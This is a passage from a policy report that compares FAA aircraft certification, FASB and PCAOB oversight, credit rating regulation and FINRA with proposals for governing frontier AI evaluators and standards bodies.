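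That division of labor is mostly harmless for toys, because few people have political objections to the size of the cylinder used to test for choking hazards. But it is a political question how much more often recruitment software may wrongly reject women than men, even if a committee answers it in a table of error rates. The public's main chance to object is the enquiry stage, and under the accelerated procedure the committee can put off dealing with those objections until the next edition.

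## Aircraft certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handles private standards more freely than the European Commission, and may rewrite paragraphs or refuse parts of the text before accepting a standard. It also lets manufacturers' employees make some safety findings on its behalf. Accepting a standard sets the requirements an aircraft must meet, while delegation determines who decides whether it meets them, though people tend to call both "self-certification". The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, were a failure of delegation. The FAA had certified the aircraft under federal rules, so the crashes are little evidence about private standards.

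### Light-sport aircraft and the maker's declaration

The maker of an ordinary airplane normally needs the FAA to approve both its design and its factory. In 2004 the FAA excused a new class, light-sport aircraft, from both approvals. These were small planes with at most two seats. ASTM International, the private body that also wrote the American dresser standard, writes the requirements. The FAA accepts them, and the maker signs a statement of compliance for each aircraft. According to the Federal Register's *Issuance of Special Airworthiness Certificates for Light-Sport Category Aircraft* (2012), the maker must declare, among other things, that:

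- the aircraft meets a named standard and matches the maker's design data;
- the maker has tested it on the ground and in the air and found it safe to operate;
- the maker will monitor and correct safety problems after the sale;
- the FAA may have unrestricted access to the maker's facilities.

The FAA, or someone it has designated, then inspects the finished aircraft and its documents before issuing an airworthiness certificate, which allows the aircraft to fly. The inspector checks the aircraft's condition and relies on the maker's statement for the rest. If a wing looked sound but was weaker than the standard required, the inspector would probably miss it.

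Four years after the rule began, the FAA checked whether the statements were true. Its team visited 14 makers and 16 distributors between September 2008 and March 2009. Most could not fully show that they complied with certain standards, according to Plane & Pilot's *FAA Assessment Report*, which reprints the summary. Some lacked basic quality control, and many had no system for correcting recurring faults. The team examined procedures and records, so it did not prove that the planes were unsafe, but the FAA could no longer tell which planes met the standard.

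Evidence on accidents is limited. In 2009 FAA head Randy Babbitt said factory-built light-sport planes had accident rates comparable to those of other private aviation, according to FlightGlobal, which gave no figures. The FAA also had to review the design of one model, the Zodiac CH601XL, after several structural failures in flight. Ordinary certification would have required the maker to show the FAA that the structure was strong enough before selling the plane.

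The 2010 report recommended that the FAA reconsider relying on makers' statements alone, and in 2012 the agency did so. If it found a statement inaccurate, it would now refuse an airworthiness certificate until the maker proved that the aircraft complied. It had also found American firms that assembled imported aircraft and declared themselves the manufacturer, but could not do what they had promised. In 2013 it set up a regular *Special Light-Sport Aircraft Audit Program*.

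Light-sport aircraft provide the best American evidence on self-assessment, which the EU has chosen for most high-risk AI. Many manufacturers seem to have signed compliance statements in good faith without understanding the rules. The FAA discovered this by using its right to enter their factories.

### How the FAA edits a standard

The FAA gave private standards a larger role in 2017, when it rewrote Part 23, the rules for airplanes with up to 19 passenger seats. Congress had ordered a modernization in 2013. The old rules specified many design details, and the new ones mostly set goals. For example, a plane must remain controllable in a stall, which happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The matching ASTM standard, as the FAA has amended it, includes a test in which the pilot must be able to keep the plane from rolling or turning more than 20 degrees in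 stalls below 25,000 feet.

A maker can follow the ASTM standard or propose its own way of meeting the goal, subject to FAA acceptance. FAA staff work with industry on the ASTM committee that writes these standards, according to the FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025). The agency then reviews the published text and announces what it will accept. Its latest list, *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), took effect on November 18, 2026. The first three examples below come from that list, and the other two from an FAA notice about gliders.

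| What the FAA did | Example |
|---|---|
| Accepted the text as written | Standards on fuel systems and propeller installation |
| Replaced part of the text | A clause on lightning, which the FAA rewrote so that a strike must not disrupt any system the plane needs to land safely |
| Refused part of the text | Dozens of tables in the same standard that set out which planes each requirement covers, a question the FAA decides itself |
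| Declined to accept it | A guide to the light-sport standards that the FAA had accepted in 2017 |
| Made no decision | A standard that makers do not need in order to comply |

The FAA can make a standard stricter with a small edit. In May 2025 it accepted a guide to calculating a plane's electrical load with no specific changes. In November 2026 it accepted the same edition only with "should" changed to "must" throughout, so a maker that chooses the guide can no longer treat its advice as optional. As with the dresser standard, a new ASTM edition has no effect until the agency accepts it.

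The FAA bases some of its edits on accident records. Most loss-of-control accidents in these planes begin at low altitude, so the FAA has tightened the ASTM text on stalls. It also does not accept systems that slow a falling plane as a way of meeting the stall rule.

An agency needs its own engineers to correct a private standard, because someone has to notice when a clause, such as one on lightning, is too weak. SB 813 directs California's agency to identify existing AI standards but not to correct them. The FAA also warns that its accepted standards suit traditional airplanes, and that makers of novel designs, such as unmanned aircraft, may need to propose alternatives. Existing standards may likewise not suit frontier AI models, most of which are novel designs.

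The FAA has since extended the Part 23 approach to light-sport aircraft. Its 2025 rule, Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC), drops the old weight limit and allows airplanes with up to four seats, according to DLA Piper's *FAA issues final MOSAIC rule* (2025). Its aircraft certification provisions took effect on July 24, 2026, when four new ASTM standards, which the FAA accepted with changes, replaced the old ones. Manufacturers still sign the compliance statements for their own aircraft, but the FAA tells them that the people who judge compliance must now be trained, and that whoever signs the statement must be trained and certified. Training should help with the misunderstandings found in 2010, but it will do less to stop a manufacturer from knowingly signing for a plane that falls short.

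### Delegating the decision

For airliners the FAA keeps the power to approve the design but delegates much of the work behind the approval. Through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA. It works roughly like this:

1. Boeing's engineers design a part and produce data to show that it meets the rules.
2. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to leave to the unit.
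3. For a delegated finding, a member of the unit reviews the data and decides whether the part complies.
4. The FAA supervises and audits the unit, and issues the certificate for the design.

The unit may also issue airworthiness certificates for finished planes. Boeing pays the unit's members, who are supposed to put the FAA's interests first when they make findings.

The main argument for delegation is that the manufacturer has the expertise. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400, against at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. Even if those figures are only approximately right, the FAA could not redo Boeing's work. It has to choose what to review, and that choice depends on what Boeing tells it.

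### MCAS and the two crashes

The 737 MAX was the thirteenth model of an airplane that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS originally worked only in sharp turns at high speed and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

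FAA engineers had judged the early version a minor addition, and the agency let Boeing's unit approve the safety assessment that covered it. According to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, some FAA flight-test staff knew about the stronger version, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not.

Boeing also withheld information. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a test in which MCAS activated by mistake and a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical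 pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

The FAA certified the plane on March 8, 2017. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add an emergency procedure to the flight manual, but let the planes keep flying. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

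### What the investigators found

The FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge Boeing's work independently, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). It also found that the project had too few FAA specialists and saw signs of "undue pressures" on members of Boeing's unit, Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

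The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) suggested making the delegation process less bureaucratic so that important information could get through, but took no position on whether the FAA should delegate at all. It also criticized the rule for changed products, which requires the FAA to reassess the parts of a plane that a change affects but not how all the parts work together. The FAA had followed that rule correctly, but the panel's chair warned that a complex aircraft can comply with every regulation and still not be safe.

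AI developers also build new models from older ones, and the EU's Code of Practice lets them skip independent evaluators if a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. MCAS likewise began as a modest change to a plane with a long record.

The House report, written by Democratic staff, was harsher. It blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight", which it attributed to regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the main factors, because unit members who were supposed to represent the FAA did not always tell it what they knew. The panel of regulators, which had no partisan motive to be severe, agreed that the FAA had not understood the system it approved.

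In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tried to fix these problems without ending delegation:

- Manufacturers of airliners must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.
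- The FAA must approve new members of these manufacturers' units.
- A supervisor who harasses or interferes with a unit member faces civil penalties.

The second rule would have required the FAA to examine the four-second assumption. It helps only if the agency recognizes a feature as critical, which depends partly on the disclosures the first rule requires.

### Boeing's delegation since the crashes

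In November 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing's in-house certification unit from issuing airworthiness certificates for finished MAX jets, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. It never withdrew Boeing's whole authorization, so the unit kept its other delegated work.

FAA inspectors, rather than Boeing, were signing the airworthiness certificates when Boeing built the 737 MAX 9 that Alaska Airlines was flying on January 5, 2024. Soon after takeoff, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off because the plane had left the factory without four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Nobody was killed. The inspectors had not caught the fault because the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts belonged, so someone had to watch the assembly itself. AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the inspector general found the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production "not effective",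 partly because the agency did not use data to choose what to audit.

The FAA's penalties were small. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3.1 million, the most the law allowed, for hundreds of quality violations and other offenses. It found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to approve a MAX that the member had decided did not comply, so that it could be delivered on time. This was about three years after Congress tried to stop such interference. Boeing paid in January 2026, and Senator Richard Blumenthal called such fines an easily absorbed cost of business, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). The FAA's limit on production, 38 MAX jets a month until October 2025, was probably a far stronger incentive.

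The FAA then tested Boeing's unit before trusting it again. From September 2025, the unit and the agency issued certificates for some MAX and 787 jets in alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported comparable findings about production quality in both sets of weeks, and it let Boeing issue all of these certificates from July 20, 2026. A regulator of AI evaluators could copy this design, because both checkers saw the same factory in the same period. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results. The trial also covered finished planes, so it could not have exposed a design fault like the one in MCAS.

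The FAA has renewed Boeing's delegated authority until mid-2028. The inspector general is reviewing how the agency supervises Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German trade site airliners.de (*US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*).

### Should AI regulation copy the FAA?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if made badly. He wants compulsory outside tests of the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release. A public agency could do the testing, or the government could authorize private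 evaluators, as in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets.

Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, an evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models, and publish a review of whether the report's conclusions were sound. That would be much more open than the FAA's delegation, in which members of a company unit judge the company's data.

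| | FAA and airliners | Amodei's proposal | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The maker must win approval | Outside tests are compulsory, and the government may block release | A developer may release a model without any check |
| Who judges the technology | FAA engineers and company units that they supervise | A public agency or authorized private evaluators | IVOs, if a developer hires one |
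| After a failure | Independent investigation, then mandatory fixes | Prompt reports of incidents involving the four risks | No investigation |

The FAA's main advantage over a scheme that only designates certifiers is that it can withhold approval. In September 2026 the FAA was about to approve the largest MAX, the MAX 10, when a software problem emerged. Its administrator said approval would wait until the agency was satisfied, according to Asianet Newsable's *BA Stock Clocks Worst Day In Nearly 1.5 Years*. The FAA could delay approval without proving that the plane was dangerous. Under Amodei's proposal, the government would step in if it found that a model posed unacceptable risks, so it could bear more of the burden of proof. Under SB 813, California can refuse to designate an IVO but cannot hold back a model.

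Approval takes time, however. Boeing applied to certify the MAX in June 2012 and received approval nearly five years later. AI developers release several models a year, so an AI regulator would have to decide in weeks, using tests far less established than those for aircraft wings. If the regulator approved models on weak evidence, the public might trust them too much, as it did the MAX.

Government engineers are harder to replace than Amodei's choice between public and private testing suggests. Even if private evaluators do all the tests, someone in government has to decide what they must examine and notice when a developer has changed the system. The FAA had hundreds of engineers and still lost track of MCAS. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a rival plan from OpenAI leaves the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessors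 largely unbuilt. Amodei's plan would need them too. SB 813 improves on the FAA's system by requiring an IVO to be independent of the developer, so the developer's managers cannot give the IVO's staff orders. But the developer can still choose a different IVO next time.

The analogy with aviation is weakest on learning from accidents. Airlines worldwide have recently had about one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, a record that rests on decades of investigations. A crash leaves wreckage and flight recorders, which the National Transportation Safety Board, a body separate from the FAA, can examine. The worst AI failures, such as an engineered pandemic, would do too much harm for regulators to rely on them to reveal inadequate tests. Amodei accepts that the comparison may not last and expects that the most powerful systems could come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes.

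Near misses are a partial substitute, because regulators can study them without waiting for deaths. California's November proposals would make frontier developers report losses of control that hurt nobody, but SB 813 does not connect incident reports to the IVOs. The agency could use its criteria to require an IVO to explain, after any incident involving a model it had assessed, whether its tests should have caught the problem and how it would change them.

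## Accounting standards, auditors and credit ratings

American securities law gives weight to three kinds of private judgment. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the rules for company accounts, audit firms check whether companies have followed them, and credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. After accounting scandals in 2001 and 2002, Congress set conditions for the body that writes the rules and put auditors under a public overseer. It did little to regulate the rating agencies until 2006, and mortgage securities that they had rated as almost riskless then helped cause a financial crisis.

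### How the SEC recognizes accounting standards

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock and bond markets, has had the power to set accounting rules since the 1930s but has mostly left the job to private bodies. When FASB opened in 1973, the SEC announced that it would treat FASB's standards as "authoritative" unless it decided otherwise. Public companies must follow them, and the SEC presumes that accounts departing from them are misleading.

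The SEC's recognition covers FASB itself, so a new standard binds companies without the separate approval that each new ASTM edition needs from the FAA. This lets FASB act faster, but the SEC has to influence a standard while FASB is writing it or reject it afterwards. It has seldom rejected one, though in 1978 it refused to make oil companies use the single method FASB had chosen for reporting exploration costs.

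The SEC recognizes only one private accounting standard-setter, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), although the law allows several. A company that dislikes a FASB rule therefore cannot choose a competing set of standards.

Section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 turned the SEC's policy into a legal test. The SEC may recognize a body's accounting standards as "generally accepted" if the body:

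- is a private entity;
- has trustees who serve the public interest, most of whom have had no ties to a registered accounting firm for at least two years;
- gets its money through the compulsory fee in section 109 of the act;
- has procedures for promptly considering, by majority vote, changes that new accounting problems and business practices call for;
- considers the need to keep standards up to date and how far they should converge with international ones.

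The SEC must also find that the body can make financial reports more accurate and better protect investors. The SEC (2003) decided that FASB and its parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, met the requirements. The foundation's trustees appoint FASB's members, who work full time. The SEC expects the foundation to consult it about appointments but leaves the final choice to the trustees. The test for trustees has a gap, because it limits their ties to accounting firms but not to the companies whose accounts FASB's rules govern.

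Before 2002 FASB depended partly on donations from accounting firms and companies, which could threaten to stop giving. The annual fee replaced these donations. All but the smallest public companies owe a share, roughly in proportion to their stock market value. If the fee came to $40 million, a company that made up 0.5 percent of the market would owe $200,000 whether or not it liked FASB's latest standard. The SEC (2024) noted in its review of the 2024 fee that FASB and its parent accept no contributions from the accounting profession. The government still has some control over the money, because the White House budget office has decided that automatic federal spending cuts apply to it.

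### Congress and the fair value rule

The fee protects FASB from pressure by donors but not by legislators. During the financial crisis, banks held mortgage securities that hardly anyone would buy. FASB's rules required them to value many of these at current market prices and count some of the declines as losses. Banks complained that panic prices made them look weaker than they were and pushed their capital toward the regulatory minimum. Investor groups wanted to keep the rules because they showed what the assets would fetch.

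At a House hearing on March 12, 2009, the subcommittee's chairman described the banks' best example, the Federal Home Loan Bank of Atlanta (Kanjorski, *Opening Statement of Congressman Paul E. Kanjorski*, 2009). The bank expected a shortfall of $44,000 in payments on three securities, starting in about 15 years, but accounting rules made it record a loss of $87.3 million. Lawmakers told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to produce new guidance within three weeks or Congress would legislate (Insurance Journal, *Congress Gives U.S. Official 3 Weeks to Revise Mark-to-Market Accounting*, 2009).

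FASB changed the rules on April 2. A bank that did not plan to sell a security, and probably would not have to, now deducted from its profit only the payments it no longer expected to receive, and reported the rest of the fall in price elsewhere in its accounts. Under the new rules, the Atlanta bank would have deducted an amount much closer to $44,000 than to $87.3 million.

The new rule may have been better, but the way it came about is worrying. Bischof, Daske and Sextroh (2020), in *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?*, collected 139 House members' public statements on the issue. In fall 2008, when the debate was linked to bank bailouts, conservative ideology did much to explain who supported relaxing the rule. By spring 2009, when FASB gave way, ties to the financial industry mattered much more.

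FASB had also retreated in the 1990s, when it wanted companies to deduct the cost of employees' stock options from their profits. The Senate passed a nearly unanimous resolution against the plan, and the SEC's chairman, who had supported it, advised FASB not to risk its future, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting*. FASB settled for requiring companies to disclose the cost. In 2004, with the compulsory fee in place, it required the deduction even though the House had voted to limit it. Secure funding may have helped FASB resist the pressure, but so did the public's anger at executives after the accounting scandals.

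### From peer review to public inspection

Until 2002 auditors largely regulated themselves. Firms that audited public companies had another firm review them every three years, and the firm under review could choose its reviewer. The reviewers interviewed staff and read files to see whether the firm's quality controls were sound.

Enron, an energy company that had overstated its profits, went bankrupt in December 2001. The next month its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed its latest review. The rival firm Deloitte & Touche had looked at 240 of Andersen's audits and found Andersen's quality controls satisfactory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*.

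Peer review had some value. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, studied 1,001 reviews and how each firm's list of public clients changed in the following year. Firms with a clean review gained 3.5 percent on average, and firms with a bad one lost 6.8 percent. Clients had not been leaving the badly reviewed firms beforehand, which suggests that the reviews gave them new information. But half of the firms in the sample had 25 or fewer staff, and the study left out Andersen because its review finished as the scandal was breaking. Reviews could therefore be informative about small firms and still miss serious failures at a very large one.

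In May 2002, GAO's *Accounting Profession* (2002) told the Senate that the system "is broken" and recommended a statutory overseer with compulsory funding. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June, and the firm had stopped auditing by the end of August, the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, *Public Law 107–204* (2002), created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and barred audit firms from selling certain consulting services to their audit clients. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. It has four functions:

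- **Registration.** A firm must register before it can audit an American public company.
- **Standards.** The PCAOB sets the standards for these audits, which the profession used to write for itself.
- **Inspection.** Its staff inspect firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least once every three years. The law requires it to publish a report each time.
- **Discipline.** It can fine firms and individual auditors or bar them from this work.

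Public companies and brokers pay for the PCAOB through a fee like FASB's, so an audit firm cannot cut its inspector's income.

### What the inspections find

Inspectors choose audits mostly by risk and concentrate on the difficult parts, such as revenue. Suppose a retailer's auditor accepts a computer report listing $200 million of unsold goods without testing whether the report is reliable. Inspectors would record a deficiency even if all the goods were in the warehouse, because they are judging whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB (2026) warns that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts are wrong.

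The PCAOB published its latest inspection results for the six largest firms on August 13, 2026. The figures below, from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026), are the shares of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
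| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Because inspectors look for risky audits, the rates for all audits are probably lower. Auditors of brokerage firms did much worse, with faults in 66 percent of the audits inspectors examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

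EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, is skeptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates only a 1 in 14,000 chance that the Big Four's improvement since 2024 is random. He suspects, though he admits this is speculation, that the PCAOB's new leadership or the SEC removed findings that the staff had proposed. A firm can challenge a draft report before the PCAOB's members and then ask the SEC to review the result, all in private. The PCAOB's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, which improved the most.

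His comparison starts in 2022, when the combined rate was 26 percent. The rate was only 12 percent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, so 8 percent is less unusual than his comparison suggests. But the rate rose after the SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, which also fits the theory that the results depend partly on who runs the inspections. Outsiders cannot settle the question while the draft reports are secret.

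### The PCAOB in 2026

The House voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then forced out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025 and has since replaced all but one of the members. It could do this easily because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be free to remove board members at will.

The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362 million, and its chair's pay by 52 percent, CFO Dive reported. The PCAOB has asked for $350 million for 2027, which the SEC still has to approve (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August the PCAOB announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The penalties it imposed had already fallen by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg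 Tax 2026, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*).

The new leadership also wants inspectors to focus more on firms' quality control systems, according to the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*. A new standard for those systems takes effect on December 15. The shift has some merit, since one bad control can spoil hundreds of audits. But peer reviewers also concentrated on quality controls, and they passed Andersen. The PCAOB's main advantage over the peer review system it replaced is that it inspects individual audits.

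Neither of California's AI laws provides for routine inspections of this type. If such inspections were introduced, inspectors could examine the records that AB 1405 requires auditors to keep.

### How credit ratings became a legal requirement

John Moody began selling ratings of railroad bonds to investors in 1909. Around 1970, rating agencies started charging bond issuers instead of investors, partly because investors could easily photocopy a rating book that someone else had bought. The collapse of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 also made lenders nervous, and borrowers became more willing to pay for ratings to reassure them.

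In 1975 the SEC gave credit ratings a bigger legal role. It requires brokers to hold enough capital to cover their debts, and it wanted a simple way to tell safe bonds from risky ones. Under the 1975 rule, a broker holding $100 million of bonds might count $93 million of them toward its capital if two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" had rated them highly, but only $85 million otherwise. The high ratings would add $8 million to the broker's capital, even if the broker thought they were wrong.

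The SEC did not define "nationally recognized statistical rating organization." Its staff accepted Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, and later judged applicants mainly by whether the market already relied on their ratings. A newcomer could hardly win that reliance without recognition, so few were recognized. Other regulators used the same label in rules for money market funds and other investors. Whether a fund was allowed to buy a bond could then depend on an agency's rating, yet nobody granting or renewing the status checked whether bonds with good ratings defaulted less often than bonds with bad ones.

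Congress replaced this informal process with a registration system in 2006. The law required rating agencies to publish their performance and manage conflicts of interest, but barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

### Top-rated mortgage securities

Having issuers pay for ratings was less dangerous for ordinary corporate bonds, because thousands of borrowers each supplied a tiny part of an agency's income. But a few Wall Street banks arranged most mortgage securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its next deal to another.

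A mortgage security starts with a pool of, say, $1 billion in home loans. A bank divides the right to the payments into slices, and the lowest slice absorbs the first losses. If the top slice is $800 million, it loses nothing until the pool has lost $200 million, so an agency might rate it AAA, the highest grade. Banks then bought lower slices from many pools, combined them into a new security called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and got AAA ratings for most of the CDO too.

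The second step made sense only if losses in one pool were largely independent of losses in the others. Suppose a CDO holds the slice that absorbs losses between 3 and 7 percent from each of 100 pools. If five pools lose 10 percent, five slices are worthless and the AAA-rated top of the CDO is safe. If house prices fall across the country and all 100 pools lose 10 percent, every slice is worthless, and so is the whole CDO, including the part rated AAA.

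The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Only six private companies in the United States had that rating in early 2010. In 2006 Moody's gave it to 30 mortgage securities every working day. House prices then fell across the country, and Moody's downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating that year. It did not build a model for the risks of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) until late 2006, after it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities. Its revenue from rating complex securities rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006.

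A downgrade does not always lead to a loss, however. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig followed privately issued mortgage securities until the end of 2013 and found that the AAA ones had lost only 2.3 percent on average. Their data did not cover CDOs, which did far worse. The ratings on simple mortgage securities were therefore less wrong than the downgrades suggest, but investors and regulators had assumed that holders could sell AAA securities at any time without a serious loss.

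### Removing ratings from federal rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other tests of creditworthiness. Supporters of the change argued that the rules had guaranteed rating agencies customers and given investors an excuse not to check for themselves. The SEC rewrote the 1975 rule at the end of 2013, so brokers now judge credit risk by their own written procedures. This shifts the conflict of interest to brokers, who gain by deciding that their bonds are safe, but the SEC can inspect their reasoning.

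Despite the change, the same three agencies still issue the great majority of ratings, partly because private contracts and investment policies refer to them. State insurance regulators, whom the act did not bind, also still use ratings, but for mortgage securities they decided in 2009 to hire their own financial modeler to estimate losses.

Another reform failed within days. Accountants can be liable for errors in accounts that they let a company include in a prospectus, the document that describes an investment to buyers. Dodd-Frank ended rating agencies' exemption from this liability. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings, which SEC rules required in some prospectuses for securities backed by loans. Sales of these securities stalled until SEC staff allowed issuers to leave the ratings out. The episode supports the argument for the immunity that the June 2026 federal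 draft would give AI auditors.

Congress also asked the SEC to study a system in which a public body, instead of the issuer, would choose who rates certain securities. The SEC reported in 2012 but never set up such a system. California's legislators are considering the same idea for AI evaluators and might ask why the SEC did not adopt it.

### Could an AI standards body pass section 108?

Under the accounting scheme, recognition depended on who governed the standard-setter and who paid for it. The 1975 rule on credit ratings set almost no requirements for governance or funding. It also did not require the ratings to be tested, although anyone could have compared them with later defaults. Good governance at least removes some obvious reasons why a standard might be weak.

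The table applies section 108's tests to three bodies whose AI standards a government might recognize, with ties to AI developers in place of ties to accounting firms.

| Test | ISO and IEC | AIUC | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private body | Yes | Yes | No, a federal agency |
| Most trustees independent of the industry | Probably, since national standards bodies govern both | Doubtful, since it is a company that answers to its owners | Officials run it, under the president |
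| Compulsory fee | No, they rely on dues and sales | No, it sells certification | No, it relies on federal funding |
| Prompt changes by majority vote | No, a standard usually takes about three years and needs two-thirds of national votes | Prompt, but without an independent board to vote | Can be prompt, but no voting board |
| Up-to-date standards and international convergence | Strong on convergence, slow to update | Quicker to update, weaker on convergence | Mixed |

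No candidate passes every test. ISO and IEC come closest on governance, but their trustees matter less than FASB's because company employees help write the standards in committee. FASB requires its members to give up their other jobs, and an AI body that copied this rule would have to persuade researchers to leave some of the best-paid work in the world.

Only a legislature can impose the compulsory fee, but the sums would be small. If 12 large developers split a $60 million budget equally, each would pay $5 million. That is at most 1 percent of its revenue, since a developer needs $500 million in revenue to count as "large" under Illinois law. FASB spreads its fee over thousands of companies, so no one company has much reason to fight it. A dozen developers could much more easily lobby together against a standard they disliked, and the fair value episode suggests that they would go to Congress.

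California could write tests like these into its criteria, but SB 813 provides for designating the organizations that check AI systems, not the bodies that write standards. The agency would also need to judge whether a body's standards reduce harm. The SEC had 70 years' experience with company accounts when it made the equivalent finding about FASB.

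## Self-regulation of securities brokers and proposals for an AI equivalent

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organization, a private regulator funded by the American stockbrokers it oversees. It writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the business, all under the supervision of the SEC. In 2026 the Treasury secretary, the head of Google DeepMind and several AI developers supported some version of FINRA for AI. None of the versions still under way has compulsory membership, as FINRA does, and only one has a government supervisor.

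### How FINRA works

In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges police their own members, and the Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers who traded elsewhere form associations to do the same. The SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", according to an August 2026 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The only general association to register was FINRA's predecessor. Joining was voluntary, but members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so most firms joined. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for almost every firm that deals with the public. FINRA now oversees about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 brokers.

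The government's role grew too. Since 1975 the SEC has had to approve most of the self-regulators' new rules before they take effect, and it can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing ones (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). The SEC does not have to approve FASB's accounting standards. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

Suppose a firm's brokers keep buying and selling shares in retired customers' accounts just to earn commissions. The case would go roughly like this:

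1. FINRA's examiners notice the pattern in the firm's records and refer it to the enforcement staff.
2. The staff demand emails, documents and testimony under Rule 8210. A firm that refuses can lose its membership.
3. The staff tell the firm what charges they propose, and the firm can reply in writing.
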